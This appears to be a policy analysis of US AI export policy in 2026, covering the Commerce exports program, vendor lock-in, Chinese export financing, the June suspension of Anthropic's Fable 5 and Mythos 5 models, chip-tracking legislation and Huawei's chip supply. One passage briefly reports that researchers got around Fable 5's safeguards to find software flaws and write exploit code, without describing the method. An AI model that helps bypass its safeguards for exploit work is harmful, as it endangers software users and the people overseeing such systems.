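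Commerce had set no limit on the number of selections and promised to accept every proposal it judged to be in the national interest. Unsuccessful applicants can revise and resubmit their proposals. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *FAQs* lists possible grounds for rejection, including weak cybersecurity and a criminal investigation into someone at a member company over export controls. Selection is therefore more like certification than winning a competition. With 33 packages available, an inexperienced buyer may still need help choosing one.

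On November 30, Commerce opened a second route for "on-demand" consortia, which form around a single deal and supply only the layers it needs. For example, a company that wants to sell to a hospital in Kenya no longer has to find partners for layers the hospital doesn't want. The route should also make results easier to judge, since each application concerns an actual customer.

Commerce has already promoted at least one project under the program's name, an AI data centre in South Korea. A week after announcing the 33 consortia, the department made a much larger agreement with Qatar, agreeing to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for the country through 2028 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate, and up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company.

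The announcement doesn't mention the exports program. Qatar seems to have obtained its chips by negotiating directly with Washington. For a rich state that wants hundreds of thousands of chips, a government agreement on export permission is far more useful than access to the program's packages. The program probably matters more to countries that want a working service but lack the money or the engineers to assemble one.

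### Which layers are hard to leave

A package could keep a country on American technology after the first contract ends, but some parts are much harder to replace than others. The ratings below are rough judgments for a customer that uses the system every day.

| Part of the package | What ties the customer to it | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the customer owns | Software tuned for them, and networks and cooling designed around them | High at first, lower when the chips need replacing |
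| Cloud contract | Spending commitments and services that only one provider offers | Medium to high |
| Data tools | Formats, labels and the work of moving files | Low with open formats, otherwise medium |
| Models | Instructions, tests and fine-tuning (further training on the customer's data) | Usually low |
| Security | Monitoring systems and official approvals | Medium |
| Applications and trained staff | Records, working procedures and habits | High |
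| Loans | Repayments that continue after a switch | Depends on the terms |

Chips tie the customer mainly through CUDA and the other software around them. A customer that only runs standard models can often use tools that support several kinds of chip, so it has less code to rewrite if it switches chips than a laboratory that trains its own models. Chips wear out or become obsolete, perhaps after five years. The supplier then has to compete for the customer again, though the existing building, power system and staff may all make it easier to buy the same brand.

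Moving the data is often easier than people expect. A ministry could copy 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of files in about 93 days over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. At 5 cents a gigabyte, the transfer would cost $500,000. Rewriting programs that rely on one cloud company's database or security tools could easily cost more, and the ministry might also have promised to spend a fixed sum with that company over several years.

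A determined government can leave a cloud provider, as France did with its Health Data Hub, a national collection of medical data that it had put on Microsoft Azure. Critics feared that the US government could gain access to the data, and after years of controversy France moved the hub to a domestic provider. But many of the countries that a full-stack package is meant for have no domestic provider to move to.

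Models seem to be the part of the package that binds customers least. Many providers accept requests in nearly the same format, so a programmer can sometimes change models by editing a few lines of code, though a careful customer will spend weeks testing the new one. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many different models, in late 2024. In 2026 they had about 61% of the usage among its top models. These figures show how fast customers can switch when little else holds them, but they are weak evidence of how quickly a tax office would, because OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models and prices.

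Applications are harder to replace because people organise their work around them. A hospital that changes its records system has to retrain doctors and nurses, move patients' histories and run the old and new systems side by side during the switch. If the application works with only one company's models, those models become harder to replace too. An American supplier that wants to keep a customer for a decade might therefore do better to sell the hospital its software than its chips.

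The earlier model shows what this lock-in could achieve. With a leader's reliability of 0.7 and a rival's supply worth 75, a state that was free to choose would switch to the rival. Suppose instead that it already uses an American package and that moving to the rival would cost k, whether it moves now or after American supply fails. The payoffs become:

- Align: 50
- Hedge: 58.25 − 0.3k
- Switch: 67.5 − k

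The state switches if k, the amount of lock-in, is below about 13. If k is between 13 and 27.5, the state hedges by remaining a US customer while keeping a Chinese backup. It aligns, relying on the United States alone, only if k is above 27.5, about twice the level needed to keep it as a customer.

A government that understands this before it signs will ask for open data formats, short contracts and the right to use other models. The seller then has to either accept these terms, which make it easier for the government to switch suppliers, or refuse them and make the package harder to sell.

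### Loans and Chinese state banks

Executive Order 14320 directed federal agencies to use their existing financial tools to support selected packages. The Export-Import Bank can lend to foreign buyers or guarantee their loans. The US International Development Finance Corporation can invest in projects and insure them against political risks such as expropriation, and the US Trade and Development Agency can pay for feasibility studies.

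Before the program started, Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* reported that companies accepted into it would get federal loans and government investment. The call for proposals offers less. It promises priority referrals but sets no money aside, and each agency still applies its own lending standards. DLA Piper's *Department of Commerce seeks AI technology packages for export promotion* (2026) says that the administration, which has few fiscal policy options, has relied largely on export promotion to support American companies.

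China's state banks have backed technology exports on a large scale. In 2004, the China Development Bank agreed to a $10 billion credit line for Huawei and its customers, which it raised to $30 billion in 2009. The United States follows an agreement among mostly rich countries that limits how generous export loans can be. Buyers generally have to pay at least 15% of the contract up front, and interest rates have a floor. China has not joined, though members may match an outsider's offer.

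Cheap credit matters more for buildings and power plants than for chips, because they are financed over longer periods. Suppose an American-backed loan has a hypothetical interest rate of 7% a year and a Chinese one 3%, both repaid in equal annual payments. Over five years, roughly the life of a chip, the cheaper loan is worth about as much to the buyer as a 10% discount. Over 20 years, a reasonable term for a building or a power plant, it is worth a 29% discount.

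An American chip that does a third more work for the same price could therefore offset the advantage of the Chinese loan, but American companies would find it much harder to compete on the power supply and the building. The call makes energy and telecommunications optional, though in a country with unreliable electricity they could determine who wins the contract.

A loan can also contribute to lock-in. If a state borrows for ten years to buy chips that last five, it will still owe money on them when it chooses their replacements. But a customer whose supply Washington has cut off may refuse to repay, so large federal loans might make American supply slightly more reliable by giving the US government a financial reason to maintain it.

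### Would the deals have happened anyway?

The administration argues that other countries will build their AI systems on someone's technology, and that the United States is safer and richer if that technology is American. In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that promoting full-stack packages would strengthen ties with allies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke of sharing a "trusted, sovereign AI stack". FDD's *American AI Exports Program* (2025) supported the program from outside government as a way to cement the American lead over China.

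Winter-Levy and Tawil accept much of this reasoning. In Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, they warned, before the first applications were due, that China could repeat its success with 5G by combining the chips it can spare with other infrastructure and state support. But they complained that the program might mostly get credit for sales American companies would have made anyway. They pointed to the data centre in South Korea, a close ally whose companies already buy from American suppliers.

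The selections since then haven't settled the question, because a list of consortia doesn't show whether federal help changes a particular customer's decision. Most governments already know Microsoft and IBM, and Salesforce reports that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. But a company with experience abroad is also more likely to deliver what it promises.

Commerce's call asked companies what support they wanted, but almost any company would like a cheaper loan. Commerce could have collected better evidence by asking applicants which obstacle was blocking a sale and checking the answers, as Winter-Levy and Tawil recommended. If a Kenyan bank wanted an American system but couldn't get insurance, for instance, a federal guarantee might make the sale possible.

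They also wanted it to publish a list of priority countries. The call let companies choose markets and explain why those mattered to the United States, although it favoured places where American help could sway a choice between American and Chinese technology. Companies prefer customers that pay reliably, and these tend to be in rich allied countries. A published list would direct companies elsewhere, but each government on it would also learn that Washington saw it as a country to win over from China.

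The program's label creates a similar difficulty, because many governments want American technology without appearing to depend on Washington, and an official package makes the dependence more visible. Winter-Levy and Tawil suggested that the foreign partner describe what it needs, then choose among competing bids from American companies. The new on-demand route could work this way if Commerce starts from the customer's request rather than the seller's.

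Even with a better design, the sales that depend most on government help may be the ones with the weakest business case. The countries where Chinese competition is strongest are also often the most determined to keep both American and Chinese suppliers, so if the program succeeds there, many of its customers will probably still hedge between the two.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025, while Commerce was preparing its menu, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership between countries on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its declaration with the United States on the first day. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which are essential to making advanced chips, took part in the meeting but did not sign then. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026.

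Members promise to cooperate on secure supply chains, reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. They also intend to look for joint investments. The declaration is a political statement, so a member that fails to act on it faces no set penalty. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reports that the United States announced new initiatives to expand the project in June 2026.

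The group partly reverses the usual dependence of recipient states on the leader. Japan and South Korea supply materials, equipment and memory that American chip companies need, so they also have something to withhold. Other members contribute money or energy. These contributions should give members more influence over American policy than a country that only buys chips has, although the declaration doesn't give them a vote on export rules.

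Membership has not brought automatic access to chips. Singapore signed on the first day, and eleven months later BIS made it one of the five countries where local companies need licences. Buyers in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates still need licences, and Qatar had to negotiate its 300,000 chips separately. Indian companies generally don't need a licence, but that was already true before India joined.

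Joining may still help a government by giving its officials regular contact with the people who influence licence decisions. It also requires little, because the declaration doesn't forbid members to buy from China. Membership is therefore weak evidence of alignment with the United States, since a state can sign the declaration, order Nvidia chips and keep paying for a Chinese alternative.

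## What the supplier can take back after delivery

How long American leverage lasts depends on the form in which a state gets its AI, because the United States can only threaten to withhold something that the state doesn't have yet or can't keep. A ministry that uses an American model over the internet can lose access overnight, while one that owns 10,000 American chips keeps them and loses only later shipments.

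### Five forms of access

The table ranks five forms of access from the easiest to withdraw to the hardest. The times are rough estimates.

| Form of access | Who can cut it off | How quickly | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model over the internet | The developer, by choice or on orders from Washington | Hours | The customer's own data and any other models |
| Rented cloud computing | The cloud company, for the same reasons | Hours to weeks | Data and software stored elsewhere |
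| Local chips that an American company runs | The operator, though the host controls the territory | Days to months | Perhaps the chips, if the host takes them over |
| Chips the state owns | Nobody, but BIS can stop replacements and updates | Years | The chips, until they fail or become obsolete |
| Downloaded weights | Nobody | Never | The model, if the state has chips to run it |

If the developer of a closed model rejects a customer's requests, the customer has no copy of the model to run instead. The damage may still be small, since models are usually the easiest part of a system to replace.

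Losing a cloud account can be worse, since the customer may lose access to its records as well as its computing power. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. India had not joined the sanctions, but Microsoft, an American company, was following European law. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

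A data centre on the state's own territory is harder to cut off if the host government is willing to intervene. The American operator has the passwords, the encryption keys and most of the expertise, so it can stop the service quickly. But the host could seize the building and try to restart the chips with its own engineers, though it would probably lose any chance of buying more.

Chips that a state owns lose their value slowly. When Meta trained its largest model of 2024 on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. That rate is equivalent to faults in about 9% of the chips a year, though some of the faulty chips were probably repairable. If a state lost 9% of its chips every year and couldn't replace them, about 7,500 of 10,000 H100s would still work after three years. A neighbour that replaced its 10,000 H100s with B200s in that time would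 have about three times as much computing power.

The software already installed on those chips would keep working too. But without updates, newly discovered security flaws would go unfixed, and the latest models might run badly or not at all.

American law still applies to a chip after it is sold. The November 2026 licence rule covers later changes in a chip's use, and Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. Officials cannot turn the chip off remotely, but they can fine or blacklist the owner, or refuse it new chips.

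Most systems combine several of these forms. A tax office might run a downloaded model on its own chips but send difficult questions to a stronger American model over the internet. If it lost access to the American model, it could still answer the easy questions. A government has to check each part separately to know how exposed it is.

### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

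Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

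The order came after researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. No foreign government had done anything to cause the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same flaws, and one of these was Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China. If so, the order kept very little dangerous capability from foreigners. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying this, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check the claim.

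On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions (Albergotti and Smith 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity to the government, among other commitments (Stanciuc 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). It also promised government testers earlier access to its future models.

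Foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, describes alarm among European and Canadian leaders. The European Commission said the controls should not discriminate, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Customers in Canada, France and Germany were cut off even though all three countries are close US allies and had been in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule.

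The immediate damage was limited because Anthropic's older models still worked, but companies that had built Fable 5 into their products had more work to do. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to look for automated systems that might still be sending requests to the suspended models and to check whether contracts or regulations restricted their choice of substitute.

The order was also costly for the supplier, Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) pointed to the risk that the government could turn off Anthropic's models "whenever it sees fit". Foreign ministries have much the same reason as investors to worry about that risk.

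In the same month, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without a formal order. It limited the model to a small group of vetted partners and gave the authorities those partners' details, according to a Reuters report in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes the resulting regulatory environment as ad hoc.

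### Rules that companies set themselves

AI companies were already deciding which countries could use their models. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of supported countries, and both leave out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking software developers in unsupported countries from connecting to its models.

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore lost access to Anthropic's models. BIS similarly makes such subsidiaries apply for licences to buy chips. No law required Anthropic to make this change, and one of its executives told the Financial Times that it would cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

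Companies can also withdraw services from governments. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israeli intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere within days of the newspaper's first article. Israel is one of Washington's closest partners, so good relations with the US government don't guarantee service from an American company.

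### Who got the most capable models in 2026

Anthropic did not release its Mythos models to the public, because they are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers did. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in under two months using an earlier version, Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

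| Date in 2026 | Who got access | Washington's part |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | About 50 organisations, including Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia | Unclear |
| June 2 | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Anthropic worked with it beforehand |
| June 12 | Nobody had Mythos 5 or Fable 5 | Ordered the suspension |
| June 26 | More than 100 American institutions regained or received Mythos 5 | Gave approval |
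| July 1 | The public worldwide regained Fable 5 | Lifted the controls |
| By September 10 | The EU's cybersecurity agency had Mythos 5 | Probably consulted |

Nearly all the first Project Glasswing partners named in Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) were American. In mid-April, Anthropic planned to add British financial institutions within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). In June, the telecoms company BT became the first British firm to join publicly (Hale, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*, 2026).

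The June expansion brought in organisations from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, among others, according to Free Press Journal. All of these countries except India had been in the Diffusion Rule's top tier. Anthropic was looking for organisations whose software many others rely on, and rich allied countries have many of those, so the overlap doesn't prove that Washington made the selection.

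The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait longer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on June 1 that Anthropic was about to let the agency into the programme. More than three months later, an EU spokesman confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The agency already had OpenAI's latest models. The spokesman credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and did not mention the US government, but Anthropic had written in June that it was coordinating with that government on access for international partners.

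In these cases the US government quickly went from being one of several parties Anthropic consulted to approving a list of users. It also approved American organisations first. A foreign bank that uses the same software as an American one may benefit when the American bank finds flaws in it, but the foreign bank can't scan its own private code without access to the model.

### The control on model weights

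The Diffusion Rule was meant to stop transfers of the strongest closed models to foreign parties. It created a classification number, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is nearly three times the computing needed for the 400-billion-weight model in the earlier example. At the same efficiency, 16,000 H100s would take about six months to reach it.

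Weights are far easier to move than the chips that produce them. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy the 400 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example in less than six minutes. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that weights are valuable because the rest of a model's design is often public, or at least easier to reconstruct than the weights are to train. It feared that advanced models would help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

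A company therefore needed a licence to send such weights anywhere abroad, and BIS would presume denial. Jones Day's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* describes an exception for companies based in low-risk countries that took specific security measures. BIS accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

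The control could have applied to foreign models too. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists a separate foreign direct product rule for model weights. A French company that trained a very large closed model on American chips might have needed the US government's permission to store it in Brazil.

BIS exempted all open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one. Controlling a model makes little sense if anyone can download a better one. But the exemption also let a Chinese developer narrow the American control by releasing a stronger open-weight model.

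The rule kept the controlled models in the form that is easiest to withdraw, because foreign customers could still use them over the internet. BIS seems to have written the control mainly to prevent theft, but it would also have preserved American leverage.

BIS never enforced the control and repealed it in November 2026. An American developer can now store its weights in most foreign countries without a licence, if it is willing to risk theft. BIS still controls exports for use in weapons or military intelligence. It can also impose a licence requirement on a particular company by letter, as it did in 2022 for Nvidia's exports of the A100 and H100 to China.

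Anthropic mentioned only "national security authorities" in its statement, so it is unclear which regulation the government used against Fable 5. The repeal removed a published threshold, so a recipient state can no longer look up which models are likely to need permission. Officials can probably still act against a single model by letter.

### Location checks on chips

Congress has been considering a way to locate American chips after delivery. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to prevent chip smuggling to China. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version that would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the bill becoming law.

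The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. The options include inspections of data centres, statements from the companies that hold the chips, and signals that show roughly where a chip is, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An inspection would burden a recipient far more than a signed statement, because it brings foreign officials into a building where the state may keep sensitive data.

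The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill and a physicist by training, said in November that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could meet the requirements. Foster said Nvidia had put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

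*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that the bill is too weak. The bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be unannounced, as some nuclear inspections are, and its deadlines are too long. If it became law at the end of 2026, Commerce could wait until the end of 2027 to require anything. Chips already abroad would apparently be exempt unless their owners moved or resold them.

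The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. It was one of three chip bills that lawmakers wanted to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures on December 3. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his approval was the last one needed to attach three bills. Congress had not yet published the final text.

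A location check shows the supplier whether a buyer is keeping its chips where it promised, but it doesn't turn them off. With that information, the supplier can more easily refuse new chips to a smuggler without also refusing them to honest neighbours. A state that keeps its promise could even benefit, because it would have evidence to show BIS.

Buyers may suspect that a chip able to report its location can also accept remote commands. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and cited American proposals for tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips have no kill switches or back doors and should not have them. The Chinese government had other reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, so its complaint is weak evidence that the risk was real. But the complaint shows how a rival of the United States could use location checks to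 frighten other governments.

### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

The best-known case of a feared cut-off involves email. In February 2025, President Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, partly because the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The first official sanctioned was its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan.

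In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that Khan had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft denied ever stopping or suspending its services to the court, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. The denial therefore covers the court as an institution. In these statements, Microsoft didn't dispute that Khan was disconnected or make clear whether it or the court disconnected him.

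In October 2025, the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company that the German government owns. The court was presumably still worried about the sanctions despite Microsoft's denial.

A customer under American sanctions is unusual, and a ministry in Lisbon has much less to fear. Microsoft's behaviour is better evidence of wider concern. In April 2025, before the report about Khan's email, the company promised to go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to write that promise into its contracts with European governments. It also planned to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland, so that European partners could keep its services running if necessary. A company is unlikely to offer such guarantees unless customers ask for them.

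Despite these promises, Microsoft could lose in court, and the service might stop while judges considered the case. The episode also does not show that a government would give up advanced chips for the same reason. An office can replace its email in a few months, but no supplier outside American jurisdiction offers a chip as good as Nvidia's best.

### Threat and reassurance

A threat to withdraw access is more believable when access is easy to withdraw. The clearest case is a model served over the internet, because officials can shut off access in an evening and restore it three weeks later without destroying anything, so they may be willing to do it even in a minor dispute. Foreign customers know this, which gives them more reason to keep another model ready. In the earlier payoff model, quick withdrawal reduces the chance that a cheating state is supplied, but it can also reduce that chance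 for a compliant state.

Chips that the state owns have the opposite effect. With losses of 9% a year, a state cut off on the first day of a presidential term would still have more than two-thirds of its chips on the last day, and could wait for the next president. The threat of a cutoff is weaker, but a government can build a hospital system on such chips without worrying that Washington will shut it down.

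A careful government would run essential services on its own chips with downloaded models and use the best American models for work that can be interrupted. Its essential services would lose some quality, but the leverage that the United States could use fastest would affect only less important work.

Washington could make customers more confident in remote access by promising notice before restricting it. The November 2026 rule gave existing data centres 90 days to comply, whereas the June order gave Fable 5's users no notice. In a slow dispute, such as one over a country's enforcement against smugglers, Washington would lose little by giving notice. But officials would want an exception for emergencies, and customers would have to guess how often Washington would use it.

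## What rival suppliers can offer

A state can refuse American terms only if it can get useful chips or models elsewhere. The main alternative for chips is Huawei's Ascend line, but Huawei has few to sell abroad. For models, a state can choose among several Chinese developers and a few others. Anyone with enough computing power can download a Chinese model and run it, including on American chips.

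### How many chips Huawei makes

In June 2025, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year and would deliver most of them within China, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Other estimates are about four times as high. The research firm SemiAnalysis put Huawei's output at 507,000 chips in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the 2025 total at 800,000.

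Where the silicon was made may explain part of the difference. Huawei had got around export controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) made by TSMC. Kessler spoke of "production capacity", so he may have counted only what Chinese factories could make, though a foreign buyer would care about the total supply, including the stockpile.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million chips. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so their combined computing power would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. In Senate testimony, the former White House official David Feith (2026) cited a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, of 1% to 2% of American output.

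Huawei's output of AI chips is limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to the processor. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of them in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

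Huawei's share of world output matters less to a small country than the number of chips Huawei can spare. If Huawei exported 5% of its 2026 production, foreign buyers would get the equivalent of 44,000 H100s, almost as many as the Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-tier country import under license over three years. China could use that many chips to win over one or two governments, but it could not supply every state the United States restricts.

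### How good the chips are

The TPP figures below follow the formula in the American rules, and the figure for the 910C is approximate.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 15,824 | 3.35 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2025) | 12,500 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (2026) | 8,000 | 4 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 54,000 | 8 |

Huawei's newest chip, the 950, does half as much arithmetic as an H100, and less than the 910C before it. Epoch AI suggests this was deliberate. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends on the Chinese foundry SMIC. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei shrank them from about 665 to 400 square millimetres to get more working chips from each silicon wafer.

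The comparison looks better for Huawei if a customer wants to run models instead of training them, because memory bandwidth matters more for running them. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which gives both chips the same bandwidth per dollar. But Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If Epoch AI used the price from before the increase, the 950DT now provides about 40% less bandwidth per dollar than the B300.

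Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's comparable NVL72 links 72 Blackwell chips. On published specifications, the Huawei system does about 1.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic but uses about four times as much electricity. The extra electricity use might not deter a Gulf state with cheap gas, but it would be a serious problem for a country that already has power cuts.

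A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a press report that the White House found Huawei's CloudMatrix as good as Nvidia's NVL72, and that officials considered this when they decided to allow H200 sales to China. But specifications and tests on selected tasks can overstate a large cluster's performance, because chips lose time waiting for data from each other. Epoch AI notes that Huawei doesn't publish some of the network measurements needed to judge its newer system of 8,192 chips.

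Software widens the gap between Huawei's Ascend chips and Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia. Leading Chinese laboratories still train mostly on Nvidia chips and run the finished models on Chinese ones. A state could probably run an AI service for its civil servants on Ascend chips, but it would find training a leading model on them much harder.

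### What Huawei has offered abroad

Chinese customers want more Ascend chips than Huawei can make, so every chip it exports is one it could have sold at home. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, though Huawei may deliver some of DeepSeek's chips after that year.

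| When | Market | What Huawei offered or planned |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Gulf and Southeast Asia | A couple of thousand chips of its second-best model |
| June 2026 | Latin America | Studying whether to deploy Ascend chips |
| August 2026 | Egypt | 2,008 chips for government data centres |
| Late 2026 | South Korea | A planned commercial launch |
| November 30, 2026 | Customers outside China | Rented access to Ascend 950 clusters |

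The offers in 2025 led to no completed sale. Stan (2026) explains in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* that Huawei did not offer the 910C because it could make too few. Patrick (2026) describes the Latin American plans in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, and Chen (2026) describes the South Korean plans in *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*. Neither article reports a signed order. Malaysia has considered the 910C for a national AI project but had signed nothing by early September.

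The Egyptian bid is the most detailed. Huawei proposed 1,408 of its 950-series chips for training and another 600 chips for running models, and said it could finish in a year. If all 2,008 were 950DTs, they would have a combined TPP of about 16 million, or about as much as 450 B200s. Under the Diffusion Rule, a single Egyptian university could have imported more than that from the United States each year without a licence.

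A sale of that size would still be useful to both sides. Egypt could run a government service on the chips, and Huawei would have a foreign customer to show others. Egypt would not be giving up the United States as a supplier. Tanner describes plans for a separate Egyptian "sovereign" AI data centre with Nvidia chips in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt*.

The states that want the most chips have the weakest alternative to American suppliers. The United States has agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, and Huawei could not match even a tenth of their computing power without turning away important Chinese customers. A rich government can afford Huawei's prices, but Huawei would still have to find the chips. A country that needs only 2,000 chips has more bargaining power with the United States, if Huawei is willing to supply it.

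Renting out its chips may let Huawei reach more customers, because they could try the chips without building a data centre. Its Ascend 950 cluster service opened to overseas customers on November 30, two months after its launch in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). But a government that rented from Huawei because it feared being cut off by Washington would then have to worry that Beijing might cut it off.

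### Chinese models on American chips

To use an open-weight model, a ministry downloads the files, loads the weights onto enough chips to hold them, and runs the model with free software. Nvidia chips work well for this because most Chinese developers train their models on them.

DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion weights. At eight bits each, they take up 671 gigabytes, which fits in a standard server with eight H200s. The model uses about 37 billion weights for each token, which takes about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of using them all. A government that runs V3 on such a server depends on the United States for its hardware but doesn't need anyone's permission to keep using the model.

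The general American export rules don't forbid this combination. The November 2026 rule restricts data centres that serve Chinese companies, and a Malaysian hospital that uses a DeepSeek model on its own computers is not serving a Chinese company.

Chinese models are close enough to the best American ones to be an alternative for most work. In January 2026, the research group behind the Huawei estimates calculated from benchmark scores that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In late 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models were still some months behind. A seven-month lag matters a great deal for finding software flaws before attackers do, but much less for translating letters.

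Adoption is harder to measure. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese models made up about 17% of downloads from the model library Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Automated systems can download the same model many times, and a company can download it once and serve a million people. The figure is therefore better evidence of developers' interest than of use. The same is true of the large Chinese share on OpenRouter.

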